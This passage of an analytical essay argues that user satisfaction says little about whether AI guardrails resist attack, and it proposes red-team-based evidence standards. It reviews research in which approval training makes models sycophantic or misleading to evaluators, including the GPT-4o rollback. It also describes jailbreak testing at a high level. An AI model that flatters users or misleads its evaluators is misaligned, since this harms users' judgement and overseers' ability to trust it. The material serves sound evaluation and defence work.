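The preference also depended on what people were doing. In a companion experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer rather than giving their own, and 62 percent preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this task forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could avoid the effort by accepting the AI's advice. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

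Later work on other tasks has similar findings. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, found in one experiment that a combined form of explanation increased people's trust in the AI but didn't make that trust more appropriate. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative research in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

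In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its recommendations (a correlation of 0.425). Following recommendations helps only when they are right. If people trust a system more than it deserves, high trust in a survey may be a sign that they will accept its mistakes.

### When people can judge how well they have done

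Self-assessment works better when mistakes are easy to see. The developers in Jost and colleagues' study were more confident that their programs worked than that the programs were secure, and 138 of the 159 programs did work. Participants in Asare and colleagues' study also gave high ratings more often for correctness (82 percent of the time) than for security (58 percent). So programmers apparently have some idea that security is harder to judge. They can check whether a program does what they want by running it, but an insecure program usually runs just as well as a secure one.

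Quick feedback helps people judge a quality only if it concerns that quality. A participant in Perry and colleagues' study got code for signing messages from the assistant, and an error message showed that a line was missing. The participant added the line, tested that the code worked and submitted it. The error message and the test gave fast, accurate feedback on whether the code ran, but they didn't show that it was insecure.

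People also have to act on the feedback they get. One developer in Mousavi and colleagues' study asked Copilot to review a working program for security and received several sensible recommendations, but finished without applying any of them. Another asked Copilot to double-check its code, and Copilot replaced a setting that would have accepted any server's certificate as valid. A self-rating given after a review like the second one should be better evidence than one based on a general impression, though that developer's program still had other flaws.

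The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the Gemini study, developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat more secure code (a correlation of 0.2), but those with security experience scored slightly worse than those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Jost and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may have made them less careful. Bappy and colleagues found no link between how long engineers had worked before AI tools became common and whether they noticed security problems.

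Writing better code is also a different skill from knowing how good one's code is. Mousavi and colleagues found that less experienced programmers tended to judge the security of their own code less accurately, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, expertise made people better at telling good cases from bad ones but didn't protect them from a bias that the interface's design introduced. Expertise probably helps most when it includes knowledge of the particular flaw, as it did for the engineer who spotted the profile-editing problem.

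### Patients and students

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) found a similar gap between satisfaction and results in medicine. In a large national sample of American adults, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26 percent higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for health and other differences. This doesn't mean that satisfaction is dangerous, because very ill patients may get more attention from their doctors and be more grateful for it, and the adjustment may not fully remove that difference.

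*Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) combined studies of courses in which different teachers taught separate sections and learning was measured the same way in each. Students of highly rated teachers learned no more than students of poorly rated ones. Defenders of the ratings can reply that an exam misses some of what a good teacher provides, such as a lasting interest in the subject. Patients and students know a lot about how a doctor or teacher treated them, but they rarely see how they would have fared with a different one.

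### How far the results apply to guardrails

In all these experiments, people judged their own work, an AI adviser or a service. None of the researchers asked people how satisfied they were with a guardrail and then attacked it. Even in the programming studies, reviewers looked for known flaws in the code rather than trying to break into a running system, so the security scores don't quite measure robustness.

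There is a good argument that users of guardrails would judge security no better than the programmers did. The programmers could read the code they were rating, and in several of the studies they knew that security mattered, whereas parents can't inspect a chatbot's filter and may never have thought about jailbreaks. But people may overrate their own work out of pride, and parents have no such reason to overrate a company's filter. Parents might therefore be less overconfident than the programmers while knowing even less about how secure the filter is.

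A direct test would measure users' satisfaction with several filters that differ in robustness and have a red team attack the same filters. Naveed and Fain's earlier experiment comes fairly close. It compared a chatbot's resistance to pressure with users' satisfaction, although the pressure was to change factual answers.

Phishing training is another close parallel, because companies can send employees simulated phishing emails and also ask what they think of the training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) studies both the training's effectiveness and how employees perceive it. The paper warns that the usual measure, the change over time in how many employees fall for the simulated emails, doesn't isolate what they learned. Someone who has just failed a test may be more alert for a while. If employees like the training and click on fewer bad links afterward, the company still doesn't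 know whether the lessons or the fright of being caught caused the improvement.

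## What happens when safety measures are chosen or trained by user approval

A satisfaction score that carries no information about how well a guardrail resists attack does no harm as long as everyone ignores it. But companies often release the version of a product that users like most and train the next model partly on users' ratings. Once decisions depend on the score, it can become misleading as well as uninformative.

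Choosing or training safety measures by user approval is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) apply the law to AI in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, arguing that human approval becomes a less accurate evaluation of a model once developers optimize the model for it.

Picking guardrails by an uninformative score will work about as well as picking them at random, and using a misleading score will work worse than that.

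### Three filters

Suppose the school tries out three filters, surveys the users of each and hires testers to attack all three:

| Filter | Satisfied users | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 78% | 5% |
| Medium | 86% | 20% |
| Lenient | 93% | 60% |

If the school chooses a filter by user satisfaction, it gets the lenient one, which lets through 12 times as many attacks as the strict one. Choosing at random would have given it an average attack success rate of about 28 percent.

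This result depends on the assumption that leniency pleases users. In the example, the strict filter wrongly blocks 22 percent of users at some point, the medium one 14 percent and the lenient one 7 percent. Every wrongly blocked user is dissatisfied, and everyone else is satisfied because nobody notices a successful attack.

Now suppose the filters are meant to hide abusive messages that strangers send to pupils. A pupil who receives such a message knows that the filter has failed. Let *s* be the share of users who are the target of one attack and would be dissatisfied if it succeeded. If wrongful blocks and attacks fall on users independently, then

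satisfaction = (1 − share wrongly blocked) × (1 − *s* × attack success rate).

| Filter | *s* = 0 | *s* = 40% | *s* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 78% | 76% | 75% |
| Medium | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| Lenient | 93% | 71% | 48% |

The lenient filter is the most popular when *s* is below about 18 percent, the medium one between 18 and 60 percent, and the strict one above 60 percent. *s* is practically zero for a filter against nerve-agent recipes, but for one against abusive messages it could be high enough for users to choose well.

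### Training on approval

Training on approval can create new behavior, whereas a school can only choose among the filters on offer. But whether it does harm depends on a similar condition. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training on these predictions does to any trait of the answers, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. In an idealized version of the training, each answer gets a weight e^(β*r*), where *r* is its predicted rating and β is how hard the developer optimizes. The change in how often the trait appears is then

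Cov(trait, weight) / average weight.

The trait becomes more common if answers with it tend to get higher weights, and less common if they tend to get lower ones. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 30 percent of its answers, and that those answers have an average weight of 2, compared with 1 for answers that correct the user. After training, it will agree in 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46 percent, of its answers. If the weights are swapped, agreement falls to about 18 percent.

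To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict user approval. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. On the questions where agreement scored higher, generating more answers made the chosen answer more likely to repeat the user's mistake, while on the rest it made the chosen answer more truthful.

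A reward model also may not share users' preferences. Claude users tended to like conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgment, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers favored them too. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such responses, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers were about as likely to carry this risk as the full set. That is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but a company couldn't rely on this reward model to remove the problem.

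### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy.

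Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and behavior with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it released the update.

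The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

User ratings were only partly to blame. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without live users, also generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Neither a better opinion survey nor more of the same tests would have filled that gap. User feedback also helped to reveal the problem after the launch.

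OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from them.

The company then changed its review process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is people's impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

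### Better ratings for worse advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026), measures what flattery does to the people who receive it, which OpenAI's account does not. They first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51 percent of the time on average.

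The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

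| Effect of sycophancy on | Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying stated source (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
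| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, sycophancy made people about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship and 13 percent more willing to return to the chatbot. The 95 percent confidence intervals were −0.75 to −0.22 for the effect on willingness to repair and 0.27 to 0.66 for the effect on quality ratings. A company that chose between these two chatbots by ratings or return visits would choose the sycophantic one.

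Participants apparently didn't recognize the flattery, since they described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as objective equally often, according to a news article about the research (Stanford, 2026). A warm or neutral tone made no significant difference to how right participants thought they were, so making a chatbot sound less friendly probably wouldn't fix the problem.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, the researchers had only one side of each story, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. This is less of a problem for the imagined dilemmas, where the forum had reached a verdict, but those participants had no real relationship to lose.

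*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes an exchange about the study that *Science* published in July. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments and expert responses may be a poor standard for how people behave in social life, where they also flatter each other. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less usable. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human standard is perfect because people use AI in many roles. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and got similar results when they used paid online raters instead. They agreed that friends and relatives might answer differently, but did not say in which direction.

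Meng's objection applies mostly to the claim that AI flatters more than people do. It matters much less for the experiments, which randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI response and compared the effects. Even if participants' friends would have flattered them just as much, the better-rated chatbot still left people less willing to reconcile.

### An early experiment and its problems

Wen and colleagues' paper was for a while the best-known evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead. They used RLHF on models that answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer, and ten programming students ten minutes to check each program. After training, the share of work that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward signal, but the work was hardly more correct.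 Evaluators accepted 65 percent of wrong answers in one version of the story task, up from 41 percent, and 48 percent of wrong programs, up from 30 percent. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Later work found serious faults in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which was supposed to favor good answers, never saw the story. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

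Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three versions of the experiment and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this.

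The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. The critics still consider it clearly true that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They are more doubtful that it happens when models are trained on paid annotators' ratings, which the paper set out to study.

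The faulty version may even be the better analogy for guardrails, because its reward model scored answers about a story it had no access to, much as a parent has to judge a filter without seeing the attacks on it. When the full story was available, giving correct answers was apparently the easiest way to earn a good rating.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to use approval only to choose among measures that have already passed an attack test. If the school accepts attack success rates up to 25 percent, the lenient filter fails, and the school picks the medium filter because it scores higher on satisfaction than the strict one. If the limit is 10 percent, only the strict filter passes. When users prefer leniency, the chosen filter will tend to be one of the weaker ones that passed, so the school should set the limit at an attack success rate it would be content to have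 in practice.

Weak filters can also pass by luck. Suppose a filter passes if at most 10 of 100 attacks succeed. A filter with a true attack success rate of 15 percent has about a 10 percent chance of passing, so if the school tests ten such filters, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 percent. If that filter is more lenient than the others that passed, users may well prefer it. Retesting the chosen filter with new attacks would catch many of these mistakes. It would also help against vendors who tuned their filters to the first test, since Goodhart's law applies to attack tests too.

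Another remedy is to ask for ratings later, when people know how things turned out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this idea with shopping chatbots. They trained one on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television that the customer bought really had 8K resolution. AI models played the customers and raters during training. Then 200 people tried the chatbots:

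| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly the same, while their delayed ratings differed greatly. But the researchers told every buyer whether the product met the requirements. Outside an experiment, people may never find out, like the Claude users who still held the false beliefs they had adopted. Delaying ratings helps even less in judging resistance to attack, which parents rarely see at any time. In the three-filter example, delayed ratings help only if they raise *s*.

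Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and show how to calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. They didn't train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a program that reliably detects such agreement, which is hard to spot when an answer agrees only by leaving something out. Training against an imperfect detector can also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

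A company can give expert reviewers the power to block a release. This might have stopped the GPT-4o update, since the testers noticed something wrong before the public did. This power will also delay some good updates, because experts sometimes dislike harmless changes. As Wen and colleagues point out, developers who spot-check a model are human too, so an answer that misleads users may also mislead them. It is also hard to defend a feeling that a model is "off" against a favorable A/B test, or to work out from that feeling what to fix. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests should make both easier, at least for sycophancy.

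## What evidence should support a claim that a guardrail works

To reject weak filters before asking users which of the others they prefer, a school has to decide what counts as a good test, and nobody has settled that. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. But several organizations have made proposals, and none of those below relies on users' approval to show that a safeguard resists attack.

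### Five steps from the UK AI Security Institute

The institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) gives developers a five-step plan. The first step is to rewrite each policy as a requirement that a safeguard can fail to meet.

The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. The AI Security Institute describes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who can use the AI from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep some people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. On the school's chatbot, these might be the filter, the login page and a weekly update that blocks newly discovered jailbreaks. With such a list, a developer that tests the filter thoroughly is less likely to overlook that anyone can log in.

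The third step is to gather evidence, which can include red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of it or assess what the developer has collected. Next, the developer plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and shows its reasoning to outsiders for criticism. The institute would also like developers to publish the reasoning, with redactions if necessary.

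These steps don't settle how much evidence is enough. A developer could follow all five, learn that an expert needs seven hours to break its model, and still not know whether seven hours is long enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers need thresholds if test results are to guide release decisions.

### From hours of attack to a decision

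One way to set a threshold is to estimate how much harm the extra hours prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here, the claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of a particular large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

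Experts first write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many each person has completed after each hour of work. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so instead of enforcing them, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team estimates the right penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

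The developer then puts these times into what the paper calls an uplift model:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who works for time *t*. Safeguards change *p*. If a novice can make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

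*p*(guarded) at *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = *p*(unguarded) at *r*/*Q* days.

A novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

As a made-up example, suppose 20 novices a year make a serious attempt, and those who finish the necessary work have a 10 percent chance of success.

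| Situation | Days of work needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Guarded assistant | 120 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Guarded assistant, after someone publishes a universal jailbreak | 31 | 39% | 0.78 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.06 successes a year, so a developer whose threshold is 0.1 can release it. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, the assistant adds 0.74 a year, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

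Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous change within a month. When they simulated a complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to do the work. A month would be far too slow for harms that take a few days or a handful of requests, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

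Many of the inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy. In the invented example, if 15 percent of novices rather than 5 percent would persist for 120 days, the guarded assistant would add 0.26 successes a year and the developer shouldn't release it. Good data on the persistence of would-be terrorists is presumably hard to find. Still, the calculation shows the developer which guess the decision depends on, unlike a report that the red team needed seven hours.

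### FAR.AI's minimum

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, along with its leaderboard, in July 2026. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of certain common jailbreak techniques reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard doesn't estimate risk. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet it with publicly described defenses that several companies already use, so a developer whose model fails can't claim that no better defenses are known.

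Passing a security test proves much less than failing one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls a failure "telling" but says a pass does not certify that a model is secure. The standard's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and the researchers tried 1,500, or about 0.0015 percent. A few reliable jailbreaks are enough to show that a model is weak, but a model that resists all 1,500 combinations may still be vulnerable to one the researchers didn't try.

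FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That seems a good use for it, since a buyer can reject the models that fail without assuming that the rest are secure. The danger is that vendors will advertise a pass as proof that a model is secure.

### What the European Union asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

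Companies that sign the Code agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," for example against jailbreaks. The more a company relies on a safeguard to keep risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. The company reports the results to the EU's AI Office, along with random samples of the model's outputs and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

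Outside evaluators who don't depend on the company financially must normally test the model too. A company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. If independent evaluators study a model after its release and follow the Code's disclosure rules, the company may not retaliate against them or, except in unusual cases, delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

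The Code lists collecting user feedback as one of 11 examples of how a company might monitor a model after release, and surveys as one of several ways to gather background information about a risk. Feedback can therefore prompt an investigation, but it can't replace the tests. Each company defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so two companies could both follow it and tolerate quite different amounts of risk.

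### A proposed standard

The standard proposed here combines these documents with the evidence in the earlier sections. No institute, company or regulator has adopted it.

A claim that a guardrail works should name the harm, the threat model, the version and settings, and the failure rate that its owner considers acceptable. For the school's filter, the claim might be:

*Version 3.2, with default settings, stops pupils without special skills who try for up to two hours from getting usable instructions for making explosives. Fewer than 5 percent of such pupils succeed.*

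The 5 percent is a share of pupils rather than attempts, because pupils can try again. For a harm such as a biological weapon, no test could show that the rate is low enough. The owner should instead state how many hours or dollars a skilled attacker would need, and explain why that is enough, as the example safety case does.

The main evidence should come from testers who can change their attacks after each failed attempt and are free to publish the guardrail failures they find. The owner should report the testers' budget, the number of attempts and successes, and the uncertainty. Suppose 60 testers, each about as capable as a clever sixteen-year-old, spend two hours on the filter. If none succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 4.9 percent, which just supports the claim. If one succeeds, the bound is about 7.7 percent, and the owner would need 93 testers with only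 one success among them to support the same claim.

The testers should work separately at first so that their results are independent. Afterward they should pool their ideas and try again, because pupils share tricks.

The owner must also measure over-blocking on a random sample of ordinary requests and break the results down by subject, because the overall rate can be low even when the filter blocks many requests in one subject. For example, if 3 percent of requests are about chemistry and the filter blocks a fifth of those and nothing else, its overall rate is only 0.6 percent.

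Another 60 testers should attack the same chatbot with the filter switched off, without knowing it is off. If 40 of them succeed, compared with none when the filter is on, the filter clearly matters. If only one succeeds, the model was refusing nearly every attack without the filter, and the test can't show that the filter adds anything. For dangerous subjects, the owner would need to run this comparison under tight security. The European Commission's Code already asks companies to give evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

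Incident reports need a denominator, such as the total number of conversations, and an estimate of how many incidents go unnoticed. Suppose a company knows of three incidents in two million conversations. Testers plant 50 fake violations in the system, and the company's reviewers notice 10. If real violations are equally easy to notice, the company notices about a fifth of them, and the true number is around 15. The true number could easily be 5 or 50, because three incidents are too few for a precise estimate and real attackers try to hide.

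The owner should retest after any change that could affect the result, such as a new model, new standing instructions or a new tool. The retest should cover more than the harm the change was meant to address. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert combinations they tried against Grok 4.3, and none among those they tried against Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 was about as weak or weaker in every other domain, which a retest of biology alone would have missed.

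After a trivial change, rerunning a fixed list of attacks is enough. A new model needs new adaptive testing, and even an unchanged product needs it from time to time.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks kinds of evidence by what a good result can rule out when the claim is about deliberate attacks.

| Rank | Evidence | What a good result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
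| 1 | Adaptive attacks by independent testers, with the guardrail on and off | Frequent success by attackers with similar skill and budget | Stronger attackers and new methods |
| 2 | Adaptive attacks by the owner's staff | The same, if the staff tried hard | Whether they tried hard |
| 3 | Incident counts with a denominator and a detection estimate | Frequent harm by current attackers | Rare harm, and attacks nobody has tried yet |
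| 4 | A fixed list of known attacks | Frequent success by people who copy those attacks | Rewritten attacks |
| 5 | Trials of ordinary use | Frequent accidents and heavy over-blocking | Nearly all deliberate attacks |
| 6 | Incident counts alone | Frequent harm that is hard to miss | Any harm that people don't notice or report |
| 7 | Satisfaction surveys | Widespread dislike of the guardrail | Whether it stops any attack |

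This ranking of the evidence is partly a judgment. For a harm that victims notice and report, such as unwanted sexual messages, good incident data could be more informative than a small red-team exercise. Surveys that ask people what happened to them count as incident data, though people may misremember or not answer candidly. Satisfaction surveys are evidence only of whether users accept the filter, which matters when the filter is optional.

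Several kinds of weak evidence don't necessarily add up to strong evidence. A vendor might have a fixed list of attacks that all failed, a trial in ten classrooms, no known incidents and happy customers. One would expect all four results even from a filter that a determined pupil can beat by rewriting the question.

### Measures against accidents

Some guardrails are mainly meant to prevent accidents, such as a chatbot volunteering a dangerous procedure to a pupil who asks an innocent question. For these guardrails, trials of ordinary use rank as the strongest evidence.

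The trial needs a large random sample of real conversations. To support a claim that the chatbot fails in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 and find no failures. If they rely on software that misses 23.6 percent of failures, as FAR.AI's judge did, they would need to check about 39,000. The sample should also include enough of the conversations in which accidents are likely. Reviewers could miss a serious problem with chemistry questions in Somali if the sample is almost entirely algebra homework in English.

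Comparing results with the guardrail on and off still matters, and for mild harms the school can do this by randomly assigning classes to each condition. Attack tests matter less, since a jailbreak that takes an expert ten hours to find is almost no evidence of how often an ordinary pupil will get a dangerous answer. Red-teamers can still help by finding kinds of failure that would take too long to turn up in a random sample, but the owner then has to estimate how often ordinary users run into them.

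### A vendor with 92 percent satisfaction

Suppose a vendor offers the school a filter that 200,000 pupils use elsewhere. The vendor reports that 92 percent of users are satisfied and that it knows of no incidents.

The value of the second statement depends on how the vendor would learn of incidents. If it relies on emails from parents, and parents report 2 percent of incidents, the chance that it has heard of none after 100 incidents is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The school doesn't know the reporting rate, so the right verdict for now is "untested." The table lists what the school should ask next.

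| Question | Possible answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What does the filter prevent, and against whom? | "It keeps children safe." | There is no claim to test yet. |
| | It stops pupils who try for two hours from getting instructions for explosives. | The claim is testable but untested. |
| How would you learn of an incident? | Parents would email us. | "No known incidents" means little. |
| | We review 30,000 random conversations a year and catch 80 percent of planted violations. | Frequent failures are unlikely. |
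| Who has tried to defeat it? | Nobody. | It is still untested. |
| | We ran a public list of attacks and blocked 99 percent. | It stops most copied attacks. |
| | Sixty outside testers tried for two hours each, and none succeeded. | The claim has good support. |
| | Sixty outside testers tried, and 20 succeeded. | The claim is false. |
| What happened with the filter off? | 40 of 60 testers succeeded. | The filter makes a large difference. |
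| | One of 60 succeeded. | The school may not need the filter. |
| How many ordinary requests does it block? | 0.5 percent, and no subject is much worse. | The burden is small. |
| | 12 percent. | Teachers may switch it off. |
| What has changed since the test? | We replaced the model last month. | The result describes the old product, so retest. |

If the reviewers find no violations in 30,000 conversations and would catch 80 percent of violations, the failure rate is probably below one in 8,000. That is real evidence, and few vendors are likely to have it. But if pupils have four million conversations a year, that rate still allows for as many as 500 failures a year.

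The 92 percent satisfaction rate hardly affects any of these verdicts. If 20 of the 60 testers succeed, the claim is false however satisfied users are. If none succeeds and only 55 percent of users are satisfied, the claim still has good support, but the school should find out what is annoying people before they stop using the chatbot. The satisfaction rate mainly helps predict whether teachers will leave the filter on, and to use it that way, the school should ask whether the survey included people who had already dropped the product.

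If the vendor won't answer, the school can't conclude that the filter is bad, because a small company may never have tested it. The school should supervise pupils as if there were no filter, and it can run a crude test of its own. If five teachers spend an afternoon attacking the filter and one of them gets usable instructions in 20 minutes, that is enough to doubt the claim seriously. If all five fail, that is only weak evidence that the filter works, because the upper bound on the success rate is still about 45 percent.

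### Objections

Small firms may not be able to afford this test. The two groups of 60 testers would work for 240 hours in total, which costs $12,000 at $50 an hour, not including analysis of the results. That is 6 cents per pupil for a vendor with 200,000 pupils, but a start-up with one school would have far fewer pupils to spread the cost across. Schools could share the cost of one test, and governments could pay for some. The EU's Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports and offers them help from the AI Office.

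A firm that can't pay for a test can also make a smaller claim, such as "we have run a public list of attacks, and nobody has attacked the filter by hand." The standard restricts what firms may claim rather than what they may sell. But schools would probably still prefer the vendor with the stronger claim, and that vendor may have a bigger budget rather than a better filter.

Publishing a guardrail's failures could help attackers. The owner can reduce this risk by publishing how often attacks succeeded and how much effort they took, without the working attacks. FAR.AI did roughly this, giving companies an unredacted version of its findings before the public release and offering that version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

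Even a redacted result shows a criminal which model is easiest to break. This is a drawback, but a criminal can learn the same thing by trying a few models, while most schools and parents can't. If the failures involve weapons of mass destruction, it may be better to give the results only to government evaluators until the developer has fixed the problem. The developer should then state in its public claim who has seen the failures.

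AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, who then can't repair it. It also says that an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. If one reported failure can take a product off the market, its developer has a strong motive to keep testers quiet. Before they start, testers should therefore get a written guarantee that they can publish their findings.

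Guardrails can also become fitted to the tests used to judge them, as the drop in Qwen3Guard's accuracy on new prompts suggests. Testers can counter this by holding some attacks back, replacing old ones and adapting them to each product. In the example safety case, the developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the routine patching that real attackers would also face. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defenses change.

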